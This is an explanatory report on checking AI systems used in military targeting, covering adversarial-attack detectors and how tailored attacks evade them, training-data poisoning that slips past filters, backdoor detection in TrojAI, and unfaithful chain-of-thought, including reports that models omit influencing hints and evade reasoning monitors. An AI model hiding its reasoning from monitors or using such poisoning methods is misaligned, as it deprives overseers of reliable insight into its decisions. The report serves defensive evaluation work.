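Yun and colleagues looked for deliberately altered images by measuring how much an alteration changed a network's internal numbers from layer to layer. When they cropped or flipped an image, the change usually stayed within a normal range, but attacks often caused a sudden jump at one or two layers. At least one jump went beyond the normal range for 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. A deployed detector has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the earlier layers from the last one. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction is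 very poor at a few layers.

### Searching datasets and models before use

Errors can also enter before the system is used, through the model's training examples or the model file itself. To find poisoned examples, software can look for words that appear unusually often or for clusters of examples that differ from the rest. A language model can also read every example and remove the suspicious ones.

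Finding a backdoor in a finished model is harder, because the buyer often has no access to the training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem, in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods on which the programme's teams converged.

Weight analysis examines the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, without running the model. Software calculates statistics from these numbers and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. This method is fast, but it works best on small models and with many similar models for comparison.

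Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. If adding one small pattern makes the model label every vehicle a "bus", the model may contain a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computation, especially when nobody knows which wrong answer the attacker chose.

### What 5,000 items a day would mean

Suppose a system produces 5,000 items a day, the capacity Manson reported for Maven, and 1% of them are wrong. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the wrong items and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published the real ones.

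The check catches 45 of the 50 wrong items and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 4,950 good items, or about 248. Analysts therefore receive about 293 alarms, of which only 45 are real. A check with a 5% false alarm rate can thus produce alarms of which about 85% are false.

The result depends heavily on how common errors are. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Items that are wrong | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Errors that pass |
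|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 4 or 5 | 250 | 2% | 0 or 1 |
| 1% | 5% | 45 | 248 | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 5% | 450 | 225 | 67% | 50 |
| 1% | 1% | 45 | 50 | 48% | 5 |

Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would help a lot, but in practice, checks with a stricter alarm threshold also miss more errors.

Even if only 15% of alarms are real errors, the check is useful when people have time to investigate. At ten minutes per alarm, 293 alarms would take about 49 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift for six analysts. Reviewing all 5,000 items would take more than 100 analysts. About one in 940 of the items that pass would be wrong, compared with one in 100 without the check.

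Analysts who learn that five alarms in six are false may start to dismiss them quickly. Adding more checks can make this worse. If a platform ran ten independent checks on each item, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about 40% of good items would be flagged by at least one check, or nearly 2,000 a day.

All these figures also assume that errors are accidental. If an opponent caused some of them, the 90% detection rate no longer applies.

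### Attacks aimed at the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors, proposed in seven papers over the previous year, that were meant to find some property separating attacked images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by tailoring an attack to each, so that the altered image both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. The properties they relied on were mostly specific to the attacks their designers had tried.

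*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) helped to explain why such failures were so common. A detector is reliable up to a distance ε if the system either correctly labels or rejects any image that an attacker has altered by no more than ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to ε/2.

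In the proof, when the detector rejects an altered image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. The image found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector is reliable up to ε, so the label must be correct.

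The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof can still be used to test whether a claim is plausible. On one standard set of small photographs, the best classifiers then available were right about 79% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A claim that a detector is 90% accurate at 8 steps implies that a classifier could be 90% accurate at 4 steps, which would have been a breakthrough. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

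This shows that detection is unlikely to be an easy way to avoid the problem of making classifiers robust, and that a very good result on a detector is as suspect as a very good result on a classifier. It does not prove that good detectors are impossible.

By 2025 the best detectors did extremely well against attackers who did not try to evade them. On a set of small photographs, Yun and colleagues' method scored an attacked image higher than a clean one in about 96% to nearly 100% of comparisons, depending on the attack. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the system withstood only 21–23% of attacks at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

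When they used the same detector with a classifier trained on attacked images, the system withstood about 93%. An older detector, which had withstood only about 19% on its own, also reached 93% with such a classifier, but with a much higher false alarm rate of 25%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the classifier, as one would expect from Tramèr's result. The percentages count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and training on attacked images can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary ones.

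In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to detect attacks by using images designed to fool both it and the classifier. Once trained, the system rejects a label if the verifier gives it too little support. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past each detector when the attacker targeted that detector directly. The three columns are public sets of small images, and the SVHN set consists of house numbers.

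| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, against the type of attack in its training | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, against a different type of attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would miss 95% of attacks. The confidence and distance checks missed even more, because the attacker could make an altered image look more normal than a genuine one. The verifier did clearly better, but without training against attacks aimed at it, it missed nearly every attack on CIFAR-10. On two of the three datasets, it also did only about as well as random flagging when the attacker switched to a different type of alteration.

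In the example of 5,000 items, suppose an informed opponent had caused all 50 errors. At the verifier's rates, the check would catch 21 to 24 of them if the opponent used the type of attack it was trained on. With the other type, it would catch two or three, based on the rates for two of the datasets. Analysts would still receive about 248 false alarms.

Some newer detectors recognise attacks that were not in their training data. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that was trained on a single family of attacks and still performed strongly against four others. This is valuable if an enemy uses published tools, but it does not show that the detector can withstand an attack designed to evade it, which the paper tests separately.

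The same pattern appeared in Reifschneider's simulations of disguised boats, where attackers who took a long, indirect route usually got past the checks. These attackers altered no pixels and only needed to know what the software treated as normal.

### Poisoned data that filters don't recognise

A filter on training data can miss a deliberate attack even though it has plenty of time and can check every item, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer*. They hid a favourable attitude towards a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, in short answers to the questions of a standard 52,000-item training set, then removed the answers that referred to the subject. Language models trained on the remaining answers still became far more likely to name it as their favourite.

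The researchers had two kinds of defender filter the data. A basic defender looked for poisoned data but did not know the attack's method or subject. A fully informed defender knew the method, the subject and which model had written the answers, which is much more than a real defender could expect to know.

Neither defender's filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The basic language-model filter flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. After the fully informed version removed everything it flagged, the student model GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to the relevant questions. When the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data, the figure was 50%. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the figure only to 44%.

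The filters were reasonably well made. Both basic filters caught every example of an older attack that relies on a strange trigger word, and fully informed language-model filters caught every poisoned item in four other test datasets. Both kinds failed on Phantom Transfer because hardly any single answer was suspicious. The attitude seems to lie in slight wording preferences across thousands of answers, although Draganov and colleagues have not identified exactly which features carry it.

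These results have important limits as evidence about military systems. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, so an attacker who could insert only a few items would achieve much less. The experiments measured a model's favourites, and nobody has shown that the method could change which building a model recommends as a target. The researchers also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned answers.

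Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering, at least in simple cases. With direct questions, an AI judge found something wrong with the poisoned model in every evaluation, but also with a clean model in 30% of evaluations. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits of the trained model with records of where its data came from. For an armed force, a supplier's assurance that it has filtered the data should therefore count for little without such records.

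### What TrojAI, GARD and SABER have found

TrojAI tested its detectors more strictly than most academic papers do. Teams submitted their software, and independent testers ran it on models the teams had never seen. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced working detectors for several kinds of model, and trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method as models grew. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those of a single team.

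However, the detectors did not transfer well. Teams tended to tune them to the models in each round of testing, and a technique that worked on images often needed a lot more work before it succeeded on text. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained.

Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to detect. In one round on language models, the top four detectors separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. When testers then tried them on a small set of models with weaker backdoors, at worst a detector did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. They still matter for the military, because an enemy with hundreds of marked vehicles may be satisfied if the mark triggers the backdoor only some of the time.

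The teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are weaknesses a model learns by accident. For example, a model that always saw cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows. Explanation methods also try to find such shortcuts. Detectors often flagged these models although nobody had tampered with them. Counting these results as false alarms is a little unfair, since an opponent can exploit an accidental weakness as well as a planted one. But an investigator looking for sabotage would wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

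Even a correct alarm leaves the user with a difficult choice, because removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem and defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. It can also be hard to understand what the detector has found. TrojAI researchers entered their method for reconstructing triggers in a 2024 competition, in which 100 survey participants tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. For the researchers' version of a clownfish, 92% were right. For a wood-grain texture, only 5% were, which is worse than guessing.

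Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge because there are far too many possible text triggers to search. The programme left the biggest models and AI agents largely unexamined, probably including the commercial language models that Palantir names as replacements for Claude in Maven.

DARPA has built tools to test defences against attacks on AI through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). When it set up the programme, attacks needed "progressively less knowledge" of the system they targeted, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. The programme's test bed, Armory, lets researchers run their defences against known attacks and vary the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). In March 2024 the agency handed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology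 to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

A shared test bed makes results easier to compare than when each team chooses its own attacks. Passing it shows that a defence withstands the attacks in the collection. Exposing the weaknesses of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke would also have required a test by attackers who had studied those detectors first.

A newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to provide this for military equipment. It aims to build a red team (a group that plays the enemy) that can attack AI systems under field conditions. DARPA concedes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have tested attacks mostly in well-controlled settings. According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER and co-wrote *A Few Large Shifts*, says there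 is no well-developed way to assess deployed battlefield systems for these weaknesses.

Nobody has shown that anomaly checks protect a fielded military system from a capable enemy, or publicly shown that laboratory attacks work against one in the field. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the SABER programme planned four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems, so some of the results may not arrive before 2028.

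### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of anomaly detection reply that a check can be useful even if some attacks get past it. Laboratory attackers usually have a full copy of the classifier and the detector, while an enemy may have neither.

Yun and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs and was allowed 1,000 queries. The system withstood 5.5% of these attacks without the detector and 97.6% with it. The attack did not target the detector, so these results measure protection only against an attacker who doesn't know the detector is there.

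Another kind of detector monitors the queries sent to a model. An attacker who has no copy of the model often has to submit thousands of slightly different versions of an image and see how the answers change, and the detector can identify such a series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade this monitoring succeeded only by adding a substantial amount of noise. A person might notice an image that noisy, which makes the attack less useful.

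For a military system, this protection depends on whether the enemy has to query the model where the defender can see it happening. An enemy who captured a drone could query its recognition model in a workshop for months without setting off any monitor. Attacks developed on one model also often work on others, so the enemy may only need to practise on a similar commercial model.

How much a detector deters attackers depends on what happens to them when they fail. If a check catches 43% of attempts, as the verifier did on CIFAR-10, and each attempt is independent, an attacker would fail less than once, on average, before succeeding. That would hardly hinder someone sending altered images over a network. But one failed attempt may bring an air strike on the crew of a missile launcher, so even a 43% chance of detection could strongly deter them.

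An attack can also be much harder to develop than to repeat. A research team might need a year to find a paint pattern that fools a recognition model and passes its anomaly check, but an army could then paint it on every launcher for the price of the paint. The defender can respond by changing the detector often and keeping its design secret, but each new version needs a new threshold and new tests. Secrecy is a reasonable extra protection, but it becomes dangerous if commanders trust a check only because no outsider has been allowed to attack it.

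### A test that could settle the dispute

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set out three conditions for a credible evaluation. Testers should attack each detector directly, confirm that the altered inputs stay within the agreed limits, and report how often the attack fooled the classifier in the first place. The last condition matters because a weak attack makes any detector look good.

These conditions are enough to compare laboratory methods. To decide whether a commander can rely on a check, testers would also have to fix the false alarm rate in advance, using ordinary data from the places and weather in which the system will operate. The available staff should be able to handle that rate. At 5,000 items a day, a 1% rate would produce about 50 false alarms, and a 5% rate about 250.

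Three red teams could then try to make the system accept something false. One would know nothing about the detector, another would know its type but have no copy, and the third would have a complete copy. All would have the same time and budget, and would have to use paint, decoys and transmitted signals instead of editing files. Testers would record how often an attack fooled the classifier and also got past the detector, how long the first success took, and whether the attack worked again on another day against another vehicle. Repeating the attacks with the detector switched off would show how much protection the detector adds to what the classifier already provides.

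A test needs enough attempts to be informative. A team that fails in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 10%, but after 300 failures in a row the rate is probably below 1%.

If the team without a copy did hardly better than the team that knew nothing, that would be solid support for the claim that detectors make attacks harder, at least while the design stayed secret. If the team with a copy needed a year to develop each successful attack, and each attack worked only once, the claim would hold even against a well-informed enemy. If that team found a reusable pattern within a week, the detector would still be worth keeping for broken sensors and unfamiliar terrain, but a commander would have no reason to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nobody was attacking. SABER's planned exercises could produce such figures if its red teams are free to target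 the detectors and DARPA publishes the failures as well as the successes.

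## Whether explanations show what the model really relied on

An alarm from a cross-check or an anomaly detector gives an analyst a reason to doubt a model's output, but rarely any indication of how the model arrived at it. Explanation methods are supposed to provide that. But "explanation" can mean four different things, and people often cite the success of one as support for another.

### Four things called an explanation

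Suppose the system scores the truck at the compound as a likely military target, and an analyst asks why.

If the model is simple enough to read, the analyst can follow the calculation. For example, anyone can work out by hand why a contact failed the size check on the Plymouth boat. The analyst can also follow a small decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data.

A person cannot follow the calculations of a neural network with millions of parameters, so engineers use a second program to estimate which inputs mattered. The result may be a heat map over the picture or a score for each sensor.

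A language model can write reasons in ordinary sentences. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and they may add a short justification to the answer.

Finally, software can link each claim to its source. For example, the words "supply depot" can link to the database entry they are based on, with its date and origin.

A readable model shows how a decision was made, but only if that model made it. Engineers sometimes train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network and present the tree as the explanation of the network's decisions. If the two agree in 95% of cases, then in the other 5% the tree explains a decision the network didn't make. Even when they agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways.

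### Dividing the credit between two sensors

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Engineers now use his method to assign each input a share of a model's output.

Suppose the model gives the truck a score of 0.1 with no sensor data, 0.3 with radar alone, 0.6 with the camera alone and 0.9 with both. The radar's contribution depends on whether the camera is already included, so the method averages that contribution over both orders.

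| Order | Radar adds | Camera adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, then camera | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Camera, then radar | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The two credits add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n inputs, the general formula for the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's output with only those inputs. With two sensors, both weights are one half. The sum covers every combination of inputs, so four sensors require 16 outputs and Maven's 179 feeds would require about 8 × 10⁵³. SHAP, the most common software for this, therefore uses samples or approximations.

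In the example, the camera gets more than two-thirds of the credit, so an engineer would know it is the sensor an opponent would most like to fool. The four original outputs are more useful than the two averages, which don't show whether a sensor can cause a nomination by itself. If the system nominates everything above 0.5, the camera can cause a nomination without the radar, but the radar can't cause one without the camera.

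The calculation doesn't depend on whether the camera is right. If a wooden replica of the truck produced the same four scores, the camera would still get 0.55, even though its identification was wrong. To learn whether the camera is right, testers need cases with known answers.

Shapley values can also hide a shared error. Suppose the model uses two cameras on the same drone and outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with either one and 0.6 with both. Each camera gets a credit of 0.25, which looks like support from two sources, even though the second camera adds nothing to the first.

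In practice, "no camera" usually means that the software feeds the network a substitute for the picture, such as a blank frame or an average image. A network that never saw blank frames in training may respond to them oddly, and the credits can change depending on which substitute is used.

### A vehicle tracker that depended on its camera

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable Heterogeneous Fusion Performance for Target Tracking*, an Oakland University thesis partly funded by the US Air Force's research office, Vakil (2025) measured how much a fusion system relied on each sensor. The recordings come from ESCAPE, a dataset in which vehicles try to evade tracking. In one scenario, a vehicle drives into a garage in full view of the camera while another of the same build and colour arrives behind a line of trees. One of them then drives out, and the model must identify which one it is.

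For some of the models, Vakil used a program called DiCE, which searches for changes to the inputs that would alter the model's decision. An input that often has to change gets a high impact score. These scores are either local, for individual cases, or global, for the whole set. The table compares them with the F1 score achieved with each kind of data alone. F1 combines the share of identifications that were right with the share of vehicles the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

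| Data | F1 alone | Local impact | Global impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, processed for movement | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Camera, simple thresholding | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Radio, Wigner-Ville method | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Radio, wavelet method | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Radio, histogram | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The model relied most on the data that worked best on its own, as an engineer would hope. But the two vehicles at the garage can't be told apart on camera. If the model relied mainly on the camera just as one of them drove out, that would be a reason to doubt the identification.

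In earlier work, Vakil's group sorted heat maps by whether they highlighted the vehicle, the radio data or both. The group compared the maps with a known timeline and inferred that radio data mattered mainly when trees or the garage hid the vehicle, or when a lookalike was in view. Vakil acknowledges that reading heat maps is subjective.

Vakil then trained more than thirty models on different combinations of camera, radio, sound and ground vibration data. The best two used all four and reached an F1 score of 0.98. A model with only camera and radio data reached 0.97 with about a third of the computation. With some ways of processing the sound data, the impact of sound fell as training continued and stayed at or below 0.06, so the network had learned to ignore it. Models without camera data did so badly that he thought they were largely guessing.

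Impact scores can show a buyer, before a system is used in combat, that having four kinds of sensor doesn't mean it will survive the loss of one. In this respect Vakil's work supports the case for explanation methods. However, Vakil attributes the scores for the larger set of models to SHAP in one chapter and to DiCE, which measures something different, in the conclusion. Vakil also warns that DiCE can invent combinations of inputs that would never occur naturally. The three scenarios used only hidden vehicles and swapped lookalikes as deception, so the scores don't show how the models would respond to spoofed signals or adversarial patches.

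Vakil also tested a readable model, a decision tree that combined the outputs of five separate networks. It scored 0.92, against 0.94 for the best alternative, in a comparison he labels incomplete. Only this last step was readable. An analyst could see that the tree had relied on the camera network, but not why that network had picked the vehicle.

### Where explanations have found faults

Heat maps have exposed models that gave right answers for bad reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses. The heat map highlighted a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. This suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, but the researchers had to alter pictures to confirm it. When they removed the tag, the classifier no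 longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

In a well-known military version of this story, a network trained to find tanks is said to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. The writer Gwern Branwen searched for the original experiment and found no good evidence that it took place.

A heat map covers one picture, so somebody has to look through hundreds to notice a pattern. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried to automate this at the Dutch research organisation TNO, with European Defence Fund money. Their method starts with test images that the classifier has already labelled, some of them wrongly. A vision-language model, which has learned to relate pictures to text, turns each image into a list of numbers. The software subtracts the average list for that type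 of object, so the remainder should mostly describe the surroundings. It then groups similar images, and another model describes in five words what ten images from each group have in common. If the classifier does badly in one group, the description may suggest why.

The first test used photographs of 93 dog breeds, which the classifier identified correctly 90% of the time. In one group of 14 images, with cluttered backgrounds and blur, it made four mistakes and was right only 71% of the time. A group of that size would do at least that badly by chance about 4% of the time, and the method had produced nine groups, which made it more likely that at least one would do so.

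The result was clearer when the researchers planted faults. They added snow, rain, blur or black bars to every picture, or blacked out part of it, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted the pictures almost perfectly by type of damage, although it merged the five types into three groups. Most of the descriptions fitted, such as "blur" and "vertical occlusion", but one group was also wrongly labelled "indoor".

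On military vehicles the method found little new. The researchers used 289 images from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and the groups mostly matched the videos. The classifier was right only 44% of the time in a group that came almost entirely from one poor-quality video, but the group's description did not mention the quality. Calculating accuracy for each video would have revealed the same problem.

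Alblas and colleagues think that the vision-language model was trained on too few images of military vehicles, and that the backgrounds were too similar. If every picture of a howitzer shows the same snowy road, the average for "howitzer" includes the road, and subtracting that average removes the road, which is what the analyst wanted to find. Another reason may be that the same model served as both the classifier and the source of the lists of numbers. A vehicle that it represented badly could therefore be both mislabelled and misplaced, and shared errors of this kind weaken a cross-check.

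The researchers conclude that the method could help human testers but not replace them, which fits their results.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look sensible and still have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A faithful map should then change completely. Maps from some methods, including the widely used Grad-CAM, did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed and looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges, so an analyst viewing an image of a truck would still have seen its neat outline.

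Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later found weaknesses in the test, which can favour methods that produce noisy maps. The test is still a reasonable minimum, but passing it doesn't prove that a method can reveal a fault. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models with known shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods mostly failed, especially with shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use one.

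Shapley values also have a theoretical limit. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing how the output would change if an input changed. The paper recommends defining the exact question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the two-sensor example, this means looking at the four outputs before the averages.

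A dishonest supplier could also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that based their decisions on race, while both explanation methods attributed those decisions to harmless factors. The methods probe a model with artificial inputs, and these models behaved differently on those than on real ones. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) showed that a company could hide the influence of a sensitive factor from SHAP without changing the model, by choosing which data to compare against. An armed force buying a model should therefore run the explanation software and choose the comparison data itself, although a tampered model could still pass.

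### Reasons that a language model writes

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint had an effect, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an intelligence cell, the hint might be a note that the commander already believes the compound is a depot.

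*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence against trusting a model's written reasoning. In tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, the reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum from memorised patterns, but when asked for its method, the model described the school procedure of adding digits and carrying the one.

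A careful reader can catch some of these gaps. In another example from Barez and colleagues, the model's reasoning gives one side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. But if the text is consistent, only someone with access to the network's internals can detect that the model used a shortcut.

Barez and colleagues also estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods depend on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 out of 37 did. A language model classified the papers, so these figures are rough.

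The older hint results don't apply to every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with published parameters. One was a small version of Nvidia's Nemotron, a family that Palantir names among Maven's replacements for Claude. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced the answer. This share depended more on model family and training method than on size. The reasoning mentioned hints about what the user believed, the type closest to the commander's note, 53.9% of the time.

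Using a simple keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, though the answers may omit it just because they are short. Either way, an analyst who sees only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had mattered. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results almost 13 points apart.

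*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises the main objection to these tests, which is that leaving out a hint isn't the same as giving false reasons. Suppose the commander's note leads the model to write at length about fuel drums in the yard, and that passage then determines the answer. The reasoning is incomplete, but the model did rely on it. In some models, more than half of the texts that had been marked unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. Allowing more computation raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is a good one, but the analyst in this example would still want to know about the note.

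*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that people making the argument tend to mix up. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it contains everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The passage about fuel drums is necessary but incomplete.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step matters. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the difference it makes:

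importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time changed nothing and the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, though the two sentences look equally important on the page. Other language models that tried to identify the decisive steps by reading did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

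Du and colleagues also found that when the smallest model reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were on course for the correct answer from the first step, compared with 24% without extended reasoning. In those cases, the model may have written much of its reasoning after it had effectively solved the problem. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the figures could be quite different for intelligence summaries.

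### Evidence that written reasons help

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model predicts heart disease and its explanation stresses the patient's age, a reader should expect a different prediction for a similar but younger patient.

They had five language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

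gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some real information about how it decides.

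Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real data, which avoids the artificial inputs that Slack and colleagues had exploited. The result is the best evidence that written reasons are worth reading, but it is an average, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

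About 7% of the strongest models' explanations were badly misleading. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 items a day, the same rate in targeting would mean about 350 badly misleading explanations daily. Nobody has measured the rate for targeting, and the study covered yes-or-no questions about things like income and medical risk.

Newer models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Tests have also shown that models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI still wants to preserve this kind of monitoring, but says developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model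 lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, partly because they can solve more problems without writing anything down. OpenAI has an interest in the opposite result, but this is still a forecast, and the researchers call their measures imperfect proxies.

### Why a source link is easier to check

Checking a model's written reasoning requires finding out what happened inside the model, whereas an analyst can check a source link by opening the document. If a summary cites an intercepted call about a rocket delivery, the analyst can look in the files to see whether the call is there.

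A link to a source document is useful even if it is unfaithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. A model could produce a statement from what it had learned in training, then attach a document that happened to support it. Such a citation would mislead an engineer trying to find out how the model works, but an analyst who wants to know whether the compound is a depot can still read the document.

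Citations are often wrong too, but people can measure how often. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked the citations of four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). About 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only about 52% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Today's systems may do much better. A military buyer could measure both rates on its own summaries with a few analysts and a week of reports.

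A correct link does not make the source true, since every report from Curveball would have linked accurately back to him. Links also don't show what the system left out, which is the problem with Moore's 15,000 indications. Some claims have no source to link to, such as the statement that one target matters more than another. If an analyst lacks the clearance to open a link, the system should at least show the date, the type of source and whether other reports share its origin.

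### What would show that an explanation is fit for use

The most informative tests change the system's input and check whether the result matches the explanation. Suppose testers have the complete files for 200 past nominations. In each file, they remove one item that the explanation cites, such as the depot entry, along with any copies of it, and run the system again. If the score hardly changes, the system did not need that item. They then remove something the explanation leaves out, such as the commander's note. If the score drops, the explanation omitted something that affected it.

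To test a method meant to find faults, testers can plant shortcuts in some models, leave others clean, and give all of them to a team that doesn't know which is which. This produces a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Some of the planted faults should be hard to see. For military use, they should also involve military vehicles, because success with dogs did not reliably predict success with howitzers.

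Written reasons need a test like that of Mayne and colleagues, using cases close to those the system will handle. It is better still to include human readers as well as language models, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does. Testers should report the share of badly misleading explanations separately, since a good average can hide them.

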